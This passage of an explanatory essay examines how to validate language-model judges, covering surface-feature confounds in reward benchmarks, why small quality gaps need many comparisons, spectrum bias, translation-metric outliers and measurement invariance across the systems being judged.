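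The predictors also had an advantage over an ordinary judge because they learned from each set's own labels. Chen and colleagues also trained predictors on one set and tested them on another, though only 2 of the 20 possible combinations had compatible labels. In those two, chance-corrected agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was only 0.16 and 0.11. A judge that had never seen RewardBench would therefore probably get less out of that set's surface features than 62.4 percent suggests.

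They also ran the predictors on single answers and argue that these results made the public sets look safe, while the paired results exposed the problem. This seems doubtful, because they compare chance-corrected agreement for single answers with plain percentages for pairs. On the chance-corrected scale, agreement on RewardBench is 0.30 for single answers and 0.25 for pairs, and on RM-Bench it is 0.22 and 0.10. Agreement on RewardBench 2 and MT-Bench is slightly higher for pairs. So the surface features were informative in both formats, and not consistently more so for pairs.

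A test set can have this weakness even if judges have no bias toward length. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of 21 judges that found a negligible preference for longer answers across roughly 541,000 judgments. If the company's judge were among them, the audit would be a good reason to trust it, but a known-groups test with unmatched memos still couldn't distinguish it from one that prefers longer answers.

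### How RewardBench's length control reversed the bias

According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench required the preferred answer to be no longer than the rejected one, so that a judge couldn't do well by choosing the longer answer. This requirement can't have covered every pair, because the preferred answer is longer in 40.3 percent of them. But a judge that always chose the shorter answer would be right 59.7 percent of the time, only 2.7 percentage points below the surface predictor's 62.4 percent.

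The control worked against the bias toward longer answers, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would now be right only 40.3 percent of the time. But it gave an advantage to judges that favor shorter answers. If two judges assess quality equally well but only one favors shorter answers, that one will probably score higher on RewardBench.

Matching average lengths doesn't remove length as a clue either. Suppose the expert memo is 10 words shorter in 90 pairs and 90 words longer in the other 10. The two groups have the same average length, but always choosing the shorter memo is right 90 percent of the time. To remove this clue, a company needs the expert memo to be longer in about half the pairs, with similar margins in both directions. It also has to balance formatting and phrasing, which are harder to count.

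### Why human votes were the easiest to predict

In MT-Bench, people voted on which of two answers to an open-ended question was better. Surface features predicted these votes better than they predicted the labels in any other public set, at 67.4 percent. Chen and colleagues had expected the votes to be less predictable than labels that depend on how an answer was produced, because voters read the answers.

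They suggest that their definition of provenance-inherited labels may be incomplete, or that people's preferences in open-ended conversation may largely be for longer answers. They can't tell which explanation is right, and they don't count the result as support for their definition.

A third possibility is that better models also write longer answers. A program could then predict votes from length even if voters cared only about quality. In the score model, q and s would vary together, and voters would respond to q while the program used s.

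The memo company has already asked lawyers to read its memos blind. Their readings make it much more likely that the expert memos really are better, but any differences in length and format between the two groups remain. A judge that relies only on those differences can still agree with the labels, even when the labels are right.

### Crossing style with correctness

RM-Bench was the least predictable of the public sets because of its design. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid the usual comparison between a strong model and a weak one, so for most questions they had GPT-4o write both a correct and an incorrect answer. They then produced three versions of each answer: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings, lists and other formatting.

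Each question has three versions of the correct answer and three of the incorrect one, which gives nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues divide these into three levels of difficulty. In the easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style; in the normal ones, both answers have the same style; and in the hard ones, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. Under the score model, a judge that responds only to quality would do equally well at all three levels.

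The reward model with the highest average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right in 89.0 percent of easy comparisons, 74.7 percent of normal ones and 46.6 percent of hard ones. If its scores roughly follow bell curves, correctness gave an answer an average lead of about 0.67 standard deviations of the difference between two scores in normal comparisons, where the styles matched. That lead grew by 0.56 in easy comparisons, where the correct answer had the more elaborate style, and shrank by 0.75 in hard ones, where the incorrect answer did. So style affected this judge about as much as correctness did.

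An ordinary known-groups test resembles the easy comparisons if the experts' work is also longer and better formatted. Among the 20 reward models with the highest average scores, the one with the highest easy score (90.7 percent) had the second-lowest hard score (34.5 percent), and the one with the lowest easy score (57.5 percent) had the highest hard score (69.4 percent). Choosing models by their average exaggerates this pattern, since a model with a low easy score can reach the top 20 only by doing well elsewhere. Still, a company choosing from this list by easy score alone would have picked a judge that usually preferred the wrong answer when its style was more elaborate.

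These were 2024 reward models, so their scores are a poor guide to how today's judges would do. The design is still useful, though imperfect. In the chat questions, the incorrect detailed answers averaged 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, even though both were supposed to have the same style. Differences like this may be why the surface predictor got 54.7 percent instead of 50.

### Knowing only who answered

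An investigator can ask how well a judge would do if it knew only who wrote each answer, instead of measuring surface features. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) includes this comparison in its study of cheap alternatives to language model judges. One of its data sets, LFQA, contains answers from ChatGPT and from Reddit users to questions on a forum for simple explanations. Crowd workers rated the answers for factuality, formality and amount of information.

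Rao and Callison-Burch built a baseline that predicts a rating for each criterion using only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer. It matched the crowd workers' rating in 68.1 percent of cases. They also tested five judges, two of them in two versions each, which matched the crowd workers in 65.0 to 71.7 percent of cases. None differed significantly from the baseline.

This doesn't mean that the judges were identifying the author, because a judge could carefully assess every answer and reach about the same accuracy while making different mistakes. The sample was also small (120 answers), and the baseline had an advantage because Rao and Callison-Burch fitted it to the same ratings it had to predict. Predicting the most common rating for each criterion was right 61.1 percent of the time, so knowing the author added only 7 points.

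Exact accuracy treats a rating one level off the same as one three levels off. The judges do better on a statistic that penalizes larger errors more. The three language model judges and the main version of Jev, one of the two cheap alternatives, scored 0.43 to 0.51 on it, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test whether this difference was significant, but it suggests that these four judges detected something about the answers beyond who wrote them.

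The baseline did best on amount of information (74.2 percent) and formality (73.3 percent), and worst on factuality (56.7 percent). This is roughly what one would expect if ChatGPT and Reddit users write in different styles but both make factual mistakes. Reporting only overall agreement would hide that authorship is much less useful for predicting whether an answer is true.

### When style is part of quality

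Someone defending the judge could reply that a preference for style isn't necessarily a bias. Headings help a busy client find the advice, and a longer memo may cover more of the problem. *Long-form RewardBench* similarly argues that detail is crucial in long answers and that longer ones often contain more useful information.

The reply is partly right, because whether a feature belongs in q or in s depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that rewriting a sentence in a more formal style should change a verdict about its tone but not about whether the claim fits the evidence. Similarly, a judge of formality should detect the difference in formality between ChatGPT and Reddit users. The company has to decide what counts as a good memo before it can say which differences are irrelevant.

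This line can be hard to draw in practice. Chen and colleagues asked three people whether various edits changed what a scientific sentence claimed. The researchers had to drop both kinds of edit meant only to lengthen the sentence, because the three disagreed too often about whether the claim had stayed the same.

The reply also has some force against RM-Bench. In its chat questions, the short correct answers average 40 tokens, while the fully formatted incorrect ones average 489. Liu and colleagues always count the short answer as better, but their annotators checked the facts, not which answer a reader would find more useful. A reader who wanted an overview might reasonably prefer the long answer despite one mistake.

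However, this can't justify every preference for length. Liu and colleagues give three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat, scored by a reward model. The correct one scored 4.48, and a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" scored 4.47. Adding a vague closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong version to 4.66, a far larger gain than the correct term gave, though it is hard to see how the phrase helped the reader.

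Even if a feature is part of quality, the judge can give it too much weight. Suppose a memo's true quality is its content plus 0.2s, because good formatting helps a little, but the judge's score is content plus s. If expert memos are 2 points higher on s, formatting makes them 0.4 points better but raises their scores by 2 points, so the other 1.6 points are bias. The company could estimate both effects by having lawyers and the judge rate the same memo with and without its formatting, then comparing how much their ratings change.

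Even if formatting counts as part of quality, a pass doesn't show that the judge can assess the rest of the memo. A judge that read only the formatting would still pass, but it would miss a wrong filing deadline.

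## From large quality gaps to small ones

Suppose the company has matched its memos on surface features such as length, formatting and phrasing, lawyers have confirmed that the expert memos are better, and the judge still scores them higher. This is good evidence that the judge responds to quality. But the company wants to choose between two versions of its own system, whose memos differ much less in quality than those of a senior lawyer and a weak model.

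### How accuracy depends on the gap

Write each score as the output's true quality plus random noise, which is the earlier score model without the surface features. Let the noise in each score be independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let d be the true difference in quality between two outputs, in the same units. The difference between their scores then averages d. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The judge ranks the pair correctly when this difference comes out positive, which happens with probability

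P(correct) = Φ(d / 1.41)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The judge is right 92 percent of the time when the gap is 2, but 56 percent of the time when the gap is 0.2 and the noise is the same. The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons needed to distinguish the judge's choices from coin flips, with a two-sided 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power.

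| True gap d | Correct rankings | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | about 10 |
| 1 | 76% | about 27 |
| 0.5 | 64% | about 100 |
| 0.2 | 56% | about 620 |
| 0.1 | 53% | about 2,500 |

For small gaps, the judge's advantage over guessing is roughly 0.28d, so the number of comparisons needed to detect the gap grows with 1/d² and quadruples when the gap is halved. In a known-groups test, 100 pairs of memos are far more than enough when d is 2, but they would give the company only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.2.

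A judge that is right 56 percent of the time can still be useful, because judges are cheap enough to run many times. If the company had each version write 1,000 memos on the same tasks, the better version would have a more than 99.9 percent chance of winning most of the comparisons. This assumes that the better version leads by the same amount on every task. In practice it will be worse on some tasks, which adds noise.

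### What more comparisons can't fix

Averaging removes noise but not bias. Suppose the judge adds 0.3 points to every memo by the worse version, perhaps because it favors some habit of phrasing. The probability of a correct ranking becomes Φ((d − 0.3) / 1.41). At a gap of 2, it falls from 92 to 89 percent, a change that would be hard to detect in a known-groups test. At a gap of 0.2, it falls from 56 to 47 percent, so the judge picks the worse version slightly more often than the better one. With 10,000 comparisons, the overall result would favor the worse version almost every time.

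Scoring the same memos repeatedly is also less useful than scoring new ones, because repetition averages out only the noise that changes from run to run. If the judge makes the same error on an unusual argument each time, the company needs other memos to average that error out.

The formula also assumes that scores keep rising with quality at the same rate. A judge that detects only whether a memo is competent would violate this assumption. If nearly all the lawyers' memos are competent and nearly all the weak model's are not, this judge passes the known-groups test easily. But if both versions of the company's system write competent memos, their scores differ only by noise, and the judge is right half the time however many comparisons the company makes. The known-groups result doesn't distinguish this judge from one whose scores rise steadily.

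Something similar may have happened in a legal exam. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models take the written part of the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models had to write a judgment in a fictional case. The exam's jury and GPT-4o each graded the judgments, and GPT-4o had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis. Scores were out of 100, with a pass mark of 50.

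| Model that wrote the judgment | Jury | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a smaller Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The jury scored GPT-4.1's work 29 points higher than Bielik's, but GPT-4o scored it only 3 points higher. On the use of legal provisions, the jury gave all three models 0 out of 30, while GPT-4o gave them all 28. Their scores were much closer on language and style.

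GPT-4o put Bielik last, so it would have passed a test that predicted only that Bielik would score lowest. Predicting the size of the gap as well would have revealed that a gap that looked wide to experts was narrow on GPT-4o's scale. Three pieces of work and one older judge can't show how common this is, and today's best judges may do much better. If GPT-4o shrank every gap that much, it could separate two similar memos only if its scores had very little noise.

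### Severe cases and healthy controls

Medical researchers have known for decades that a test can look more accurate than it is when investigators try it on people who are easy to tell apart. In their classic 1978 article, *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein asked why many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after an optimistic start. One reason was that the studies had not included a broad enough range of sick and healthy people. Researchers now call this problem spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect.

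Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain how this effect arises. Many diagnoses depend on whether a continuous quantity, such as blood sugar, is above a cutoff. Every test measures that quantity with some error, which is most likely to change the diagnosis of people close to the cutoff. A study that includes few such people will therefore find few mistakes. For instance, a pregnancy test would appear more accurate in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are only just pregnant.

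They also give a hypothetical example. A study tests 40 patients with bacterial infections from an ear, nose and throat clinic, and 60 people from an orthopedic clinic as controls. The test is right for 97 percent of each group. In the general population, the same test detects only 72 percent of infections and correctly clears 92 percent of people without one. If 10 percent of a family doctor's patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78 percent of the time based on the study's figures, but 50 percent of the time based on the general population figures.

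*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes designs that compare "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites a review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 studies, which found that studies recruiting patients and controls separately overstated performance, measured as an odds ratio, about threefold. This sounds larger than it is, because a test that was right for 80 percent of both the sick and the healthy would appear to be right for about 87 percent.

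A known-groups test that compares senior lawyers with a weak model has the same design, since it leaves out memos of intermediate quality. If the judge's errors are random, though, lower accuracy on close cases is a smaller problem for a company ranking two systems than for a doctor. The company can average over many memos, while the doctor has to diagnose each patient, often from one result.

### Translation metrics and a few bad systems

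Researchers in machine translation ran into a version of this problem before language model judges were common. They score translations with automatic metrics, most of which compare a system's output with a human translation. To validate a metric, they correlate its scores for a set of translation systems with human ratings of those systems.

That correlation depends on how much the systems differ. Suppose a metric's score for each system has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the human ratings are perfect, and the systems' true quality has a standard deviation of s. The correlation is then

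r = s / √(s² + 1).

It is 0.89 when s is 2 and 0.20 when s is 0.2, though the metric is equally noisy in both cases.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, measured this effect in data from the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation. For each pair of languages, they identified systems with human ratings far from the median and recalculated the correlations without them. Some of the results were:

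| Metric | Languages | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-2 | English to German | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| YiSi-1 | English to German | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| BLEU | English to German | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| BLEU | English to Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| BLEU | Gujarati to English | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Two of the 22 English-to-German systems were outliers. YiSi-2 correctly gave the more extreme one a low score, but its scores for the 20 ordinary systems had essentially no relation to the human ratings. YiSi-2 would have passed a known-groups test that used that outlier as the low group. BLEU looked almost as good as YiSi-1 across all 22 systems, but there was a clear difference between them once the two outliers were removed.

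Removing outliers doesn't always lower the correlation. It rose for Gujarati to English because most metrics had scored a bad system too highly. Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting the correlation only with outliers removed, since this can hide a serious mistake on an easy case.

Mathur and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between the quality of the systems and the reliability of the metrics. They suggest that reliability depends on how close the systems are to one another, as the formula for r would predict. They therefore question the popular explanation that metrics work on bad translations and fail on good ones. An earlier analysis had seemed to support that explanation, because in 7 of 18 language pairs the correlation fell toward zero or below as the set was narrowed to the best four systems. But a correlation among four similar systems is extremely unstable.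 For German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human judgments on the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 on those ranked first to fourth.

### The top of a retrieval leaderboard

The same question came up for language model judges in information retrieval, where systems search a collection for passages relevant to a query. In the TREC 2024 retrieval competition, organizers compared human relevance ratings with those of UMBRELA, a language model judge. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded from the results that UMBRELA could replace human raters.

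Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagreed. Over all 75 systems, the human and automatic rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, which means they put about 5 percent of pairs in opposite orders. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Among the 20 systems that people rated highest, tau was 0.51, with 24 percent of pairs in opposite orders. Among the top 15, it was 0.56. UMBRELA ranked the people's top system sixth, and its own top system was fifth in the human ranking. Clarke and Dietz argue that the weakest systems inflate the overall figure because any evaluation can separate them from the rest, whereas a researcher usually wants to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones.

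One team deliberately designed an entry to exploit automatic judges, but people ranked it 28th, so it can't account for the disagreement within the top 20. People judged only 27 queries, and Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that statistical noise could explain some of the differences. A second group of human assessors might also have ordered the top 20 differently, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much of the fall to 0.51 is due to UMBRELA. The result still undermines the argument for replacing people, because the 0.89 was not good evidence about the top of the ranking.

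Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, avoided some of this uncertainty by creating small differences on purpose. They used human relevance labels for two sets of queries to put the search results in the best possible order, then made five worse versions by swapping top results with bottom ones. Measured by the human labels, every difference between two versions was statistically significant.

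Their published scores let us compare wide and narrow gaps. The six versions form 15 pairs for each set of queries, or 30 in total. In 22 pairs, the human-based scores differed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Gemini 1.5 Pro ordered all 22 correctly. In the other eight, the difference was under 0.04, and Gemini ordered four correctly. The pairs overlap, so these are not 30 independent trials, but the pattern matches what the accuracy formula predicts. Gemini's scores also showed no significant difference between two real systems that human ratings separated easily (p < 0.001).

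Verdicts on single pairs of passages also get less reliable as the gap narrows. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models to choose the more relevant of two passages that people had graded differently. They showed each model every pair in both orders and counted a tie if its choice changed with the order. The tie rates ranged from 24 to 45 percent.

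A simple model explains why ties are more common when passages are close in relevance. Suppose a judge scores each passage and adds a fixed bonus to whichever comes first. If the relevance scores differ by less than the bonus, the verdict changes with the order, which counts as a tie. Yu and colleagues found more ties in closer pairs. But the language models also tied on nearly a third of the pairs that set a top-graded passage against an irrelevant one, so even a wide gap in human grades was often too small to prevent a tie.

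These ties waste comparisons more than they distort the ranking. Qwen-3-8B chose the better passage in 51 percent of pairs from one data set, tied in 45 percent and chose the worse passage in both orders in only 4 percent. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, the better passage still has a win rate of 73 percent. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger judges would probably tie less often.

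### Running the same leaderboard ten times

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested whether a company would get the same ranking if it ran its whole evaluation again. The judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models, compared answers from ten models with those of a fixed baseline model on 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark. Three of the judges also did this on 805 prompts from AlpacaEval 2. Ayyagari ran each judge ten times on identical answers, with the randomness setting at zero.

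On Arena-Hard, two runs of Gemini still disagreed on 4.9 percent of comparisons. The verdict changed at least once on 12.5 percent of comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time. Ayyagari treats these comparisons as a rough stand-in for close calls.

Almost all of this averaged out at the top of the leaderboard. Every judge kept the same model in first place in all ten runs, and Gemini's top three and top five also stayed the same. Farther down, Gemini reversed the order of two Llama models in 4 of 10 AlpacaEval runs. Their win rates against the baseline were 39.6 and 39.3 percent.

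A ranking can come out the same every time and still depend on which prompts the benchmark contains. Ayyagari therefore repeatedly resampled the prompts and runs, and checked whether each model stayed ahead of the one just below it in at least 95 percent of the samples. Of the nine neighboring pairs in a ten-model leaderboard, six or seven failed this check on Arena-Hard and two to four failed on AlpacaEval, depending on the judge.

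Most of this uncertainty came from the prompts. When Ayyagari resampled only the prompts, six of Gemini's nine pairs on Arena-Hard failed, and resampling the runs as well did not change that number. Resampling only the runs made three fail. Across all seven combinations of judge and benchmark, resampling runs in addition to prompts never made more than one further pair fail. The clearest example is Claude Haiku 4.5, which changed only 0.13 percent of its Arena-Hard verdicts between runs, but seven of its nine neighboring pairs still failed the check.

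A company with a similar problem should therefore pay for new tasks before repeated runs. The exact counts depend on how similar the ten models were, as Ayyagari notes, so a more varied set would have had fewer unresolved pairs. The experiment also didn't involve human ratings, so a model that came first in every run may not have written the best answers. More prompts would reduce the uncertainty Ayyagari measured, but they wouldn't remove any bias in the judge.

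### The argument that wide gaps matter more

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that researchers worry too much about pairs that are close in quality. They claim that pairs with a large quality gap provide most of the information about whether a judge can recover a ranking, and that common measures of a judge's reliability obscure this by counting every pair equally. If they are right, a known-groups test is more useful than the results above suggest.

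Their argument uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking. Each item has a strength θ, and item i beats item j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ), where Δ = θᵢ − θⱼ.

The log-odds that the stronger item wins equal |Δ|. If Δ is 0.1, the stronger item wins 52 percent of the time. If Δ is 3, it wins 95 percent of the time, which makes it 20 times as likely to win as the weaker item. A wrong verdict on a wide pair is therefore good evidence that something is wrong with the judge, but a wrong verdict on a close pair is hardly any evidence of that.

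Errors on pairs with a large quality gap also distort the ranking more. A text in the middle has close neighbors above and below it, so random mistakes on close pairs move it in both directions and tend to cancel. Mistakes on pairs with a large gap always lower good texts and raise bad ones.

Brocai and Becker tested this with simulated judges that all agreed with simulated human choices in exactly 60 percent of pairs. The judges differed only in where they made their mistakes. Some spread them evenly, and others concentrated them on wide pairs. The more a judge's mistakes fell on wide pairs, the worse its final ranking matched the true one, so a company comparing these judges by agreement rate could not have told which ranked best.

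They then had six small and medium-sized models compare real texts. One set contained 200 school reading passages, which teachers had compared for how easy they were to understand. The other contained 200 student essays with human grades from 1 to 6. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and Brocai and Becker measured its consistency, meaning how often it chose the same text both times. Close pairs were the quarter with the smallest gap in human ratings, and far pairs the quarter with the largest. Three judges' results on the reading passages show the pattern:

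| Judge | Consistency, close pairs | Consistency, far pairs | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |

GPT-5.4-nano was more consistent than GPT-5.4-mini on close pairs but produced a clearly worse ranking. Gemma-3-4B almost always changed its verdict on close pairs, but its ranking was about as good as GPT-5.4-nano's.

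Across all 12 combinations of judge and data set, consistency on far pairs correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy, compared with 0.25 for close pairs and 0.56 for all pairs together. Only the far-pair correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But 12 points is a small sample, especially when each judge supplies two of them. By a rough calculation, the close-pair data are compatible with any correlation from about −0.4 to 0.7. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that they could have missed moderate effects, so the study is better evidence that far-pair consistency is related to ranking accuracy than that close-pair consistency is unrelated to it.

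The result also depends on what the judges had to rank. Two hundred essays with grades from 1 to 6 include many pairs with large differences in grade, and a judge can match the human ranking fairly well by getting those right while nearly guessing about the rest. Brocai and Becker say that Gemma-3-4B couldn't distinguish between the texts in the middle. They also say that pairs close in quality will matter more as judges improve and as people use them to rank state-of-the-art models with similar performance. Both of their data sets come from education, and they caution that the results may not carry over to leaderboards.

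Their own model shows why the use matters. The size of Δ measures how strongly a wrong verdict counts against the judge. Fisher information, a separate quantity, measures how much a verdict reveals about the gap between two items. In the Bradley-Terry model it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the stronger item wins. This is 0.25 for two equal items and only about 0.045 when Δ is 3. Comparisons across a wide gap are therefore a good way to test whether a judge works at all, which is how the company used its expert memos. If the judge works, the company will learn more about which of its two versions is better by comparing them directly than by comparing each with a much weaker system. It will still need hundreds of comparisons if the gap is as small as 0.2.

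## Whether one scale holds for every system judged

A company that compares two versions of its system over hundreds of memos assumes that a point on the judge's scale means the same thing for both. If the judge gives one version an extra half point for its style, the difference between their scores no longer reflects quality alone. The assumption is called measurement invariance, and it is one of the properties in the COSMIN guideline. Psychologists test it before comparing, for example, two countries' average scores on a personality questionnaire.

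### Equal quality, equal distribution of scores

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue against giving language models personality and intelligence tests designed for people, because a test may not measure the same thing in a model as in a person. They use a definition of measurement invariance from a 1993 article by Meredith. Applied to judges, it requires that for every score x, quality q and system g,

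P(J ≤ x | quality = q, system = g) = P(J ≤ x | quality = q).

Under this definition, once we know how good a memo is, knowing which system wrote it doesn't help us predict its score. Systems can still differ in quality, and one that writes better memos should get higher scores.

Sühr and colleagues explain the idea with a linear model, which for a judge's score is

J = α + λq + e.

The intercept α is the average score of a system's outputs at a reference level of quality, q = 0. The loading λ is how many points the score rises when quality rises by one, and e is noise. In the earlier model, J = aq + bs + e, the loading was a. If a system has a typical style, b times its average s becomes part of its intercept.

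Full invariance requires every system to have the same intercept, loading and distribution of noise. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings. Suppose the judge's scores rise by one point per unit of quality for both versions, but version B always gets an extra half point. The company can then use the scores to see how much B has improved since last month, provided B's style hasn't changed, but not to decide whether B is better than A.

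When loadings are unequal, the same real improvement changes the two versions' scores by different amounts. If λ is 1 for version A and 0.5 for version B, B's score rises half as much as A's, so the company may abandon changes to B that were working.

### Rubric criteria that favor one system

Invariance can also fail for a single criterion in a rubric. Educational testers call this differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of getting a question right. Suppose a rubric gives one point for stating the recommendation under its own heading. Among equally good memos, those from version B earn the point 90 percent of the time and those from version A earn it 40 percent of the time. This criterion gives B an average advantage of 0.5 points that is unrelated to quality.

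A difference in pass rates alone doesn't establish differential item functioning, because B's memos might be better. The investigator has to compare memos of equal quality. Testers often use the total score as a stand-in for ability, but if most of the criteria favor B, the total favors B too. A company would do better to match memos using lawyers' blind ratings.

Two criteria can also favor different systems, and these biases can cancel out in the total. The total is then fair on average, but dropping one of the criteria or changing its weight would make it unfair.

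*Rating the Raters* (2026) describes related techniques, called differential rater functioning, for checking whether a rater is biased toward particular conditions or groups. They can measure, for example, whether a language model rates more strictly when the questions come in the opposite order. They could also test whether a judge is stricter with one system's memos than with another's.

### Why a known-groups test can't check this

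Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average quality of the expert memos and the model memos, and α₁ and α₂ their intercepts. If the loading is the same for both groups, the expected difference between their average scores is

λ(μ₁ − μ₂) + (α₁ − α₂).

The company observes only the sum. A lead of 2 points for the experts could come from any of these combinations, among many others:

| Loading | True quality gap | Difference in intercepts | Observed lead |
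|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

Invariance holds only in the first row. In the last row, the experts' memos are actually worse. Having lawyers read the memos blind could rule out the bottom two rows, but could not distinguish the first from the second.

Even a complete breakdown of this gap would describe only the lawyers and the old model. Versions A and B have their own intercepts, and neither was in the test.

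Suppose A is better by 0.2 and the loading is 1, but B earns 0.5 points for its style, as with the heading criterion. B then leads by 0.3 on average. If the difference between their scores on a task has a standard deviation of 1.41, the standard error of B's average lead after n tasks is 1.41/√n.

| Tasks | Standard error | B's lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 6.7 |
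| 10,000 | 0.014 | 21 |

With 1,000 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for B's lead runs from about 0.21 to 0.39, although B is actually worse by 0.2. Adding more tasks would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, make the same objection to leaderboards that rely on more comparisons to make up for unreliable judges. They add a term to the Bradley-Terry model for the judge's affinity for each system. On MT-Bench, they estimate GPT-4's affinity for models from its own family at 0.411, which would turn an even contest into a 60 percent win rate for those models. They call this affinity a violation of measurement invariance.

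That estimate deserves little weight. It has no confidence interval, and the correction raised the ratings of models related to the judge, when removing a bias in their favor should have lowered them. Katoch and colleagues also say GPT-4 judged the comparisons. With only one judge, the comparisons can't separate a system's ability from the judge's affinity for it. The memo company has the same problem.

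### Stretched scales and reversed rankings

Some distortions of the scale don't change which system scores higher. If the judge takes two points off every memo, or doubles every difference, the two systems keep their order. When both systems have the same loading λ, the order of their averages reverses only if the intercepts favor the worse system by more than λ times the true gap. With λ = 1, a judge that scores B half a point too high reverses the order when A is better by 0.2, but not when A is better by 1.

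Even if a judge uses the same scale for every system, it can rank the systems in the wrong order when its scores don't rise evenly with quality. Suppose all of system A's memos have a quality of 6, while half of system B's are at 4 and half at 7. A's average quality is higher, 6 to 5.5. Now suppose the judge scores memos at 4 and 6 correctly but gives a 10 to any memo at 7. It still orders every pair of memos correctly, but B's average score is 7 and A's is 6.

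Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, examine how far judges' scales can differ from people's. They used a survey in which workers rated AI responses to tasks from occupations the workers had experience in, on a scale from 1 to 9 where 7 or higher meant acceptable without edits. Workers found 61.1 percent of the responses acceptable. All 33 judge configurations ordered responses better than chance, but their estimates of the acceptable share ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 percent.

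Claude Opus 4.7 was the strictest judge, scoring responses 3.23 points lower than workers did on average. If it had taken exactly 3.23 points off every response, a company could still have used its scores to rank two systems, but not to estimate what share of memos were good enough to send to clients. That share can also be wrong when the average score is nearly right. One configuration of GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.12 points too high on average, but it overstated the acceptable share by 17.3 percentage points because its scores clustered near the cutoff.

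The judges' strictness also varied from task to task. Lyu and Thompson found over 7,000 cases in which a judge agreed with workers on the order of responses within each of two tasks, but disagreed on which task's responses were better on average. Some of these cases are probably noise, since only one worker rated each response. If they are partly real, though, a company that tests one version on contracts and the other on tax questions could get the wrong ranking, even from a judge that orders responses well within each task. Giving both versions the same tasks removes most of this problem, because the judge's extra strictness on a task then applies to both.

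It can be hard to tell a stretched scale from a difference in intercepts. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) studied the output of a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into code people can read. Claude Sonnet 5 cleaned up the code, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the usefulness of both versions from 1 to 5. A volunteer who didn't know the hypotheses also rated both versions in 20 of the pairs.

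| Rater | Original output | Cleaned-up code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

Both preferred the cleaned-up code in nearly every pair, but the judge's gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large. They disagreed mostly about the original output.

If the volunteer's gap was right, the judge's loading may be 2.8 times too large, in which case it would exaggerate differences but rank other code correctly. Or the judge may have the right loading but favor polished code by 2.2 points, so it could prefer a polished version that was clearly worse. We can't tell these explanations apart from two group averages, but ratings that vary within each group could help. However, the volunteer had no experience in reverse engineering, so the judge's gap may be closer than the volunteer's to what an expert would report.

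### Stories that people rated about equally

If two groups are equally good, the term λ(μ₁ − μ₂) is zero and any gap in their scores is a difference in intercepts. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, studied a case close to this. They took 100 human stories from a Reddit forum and had five models write 20 stories each. In all, 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, without knowing who wrote them. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, did the same.

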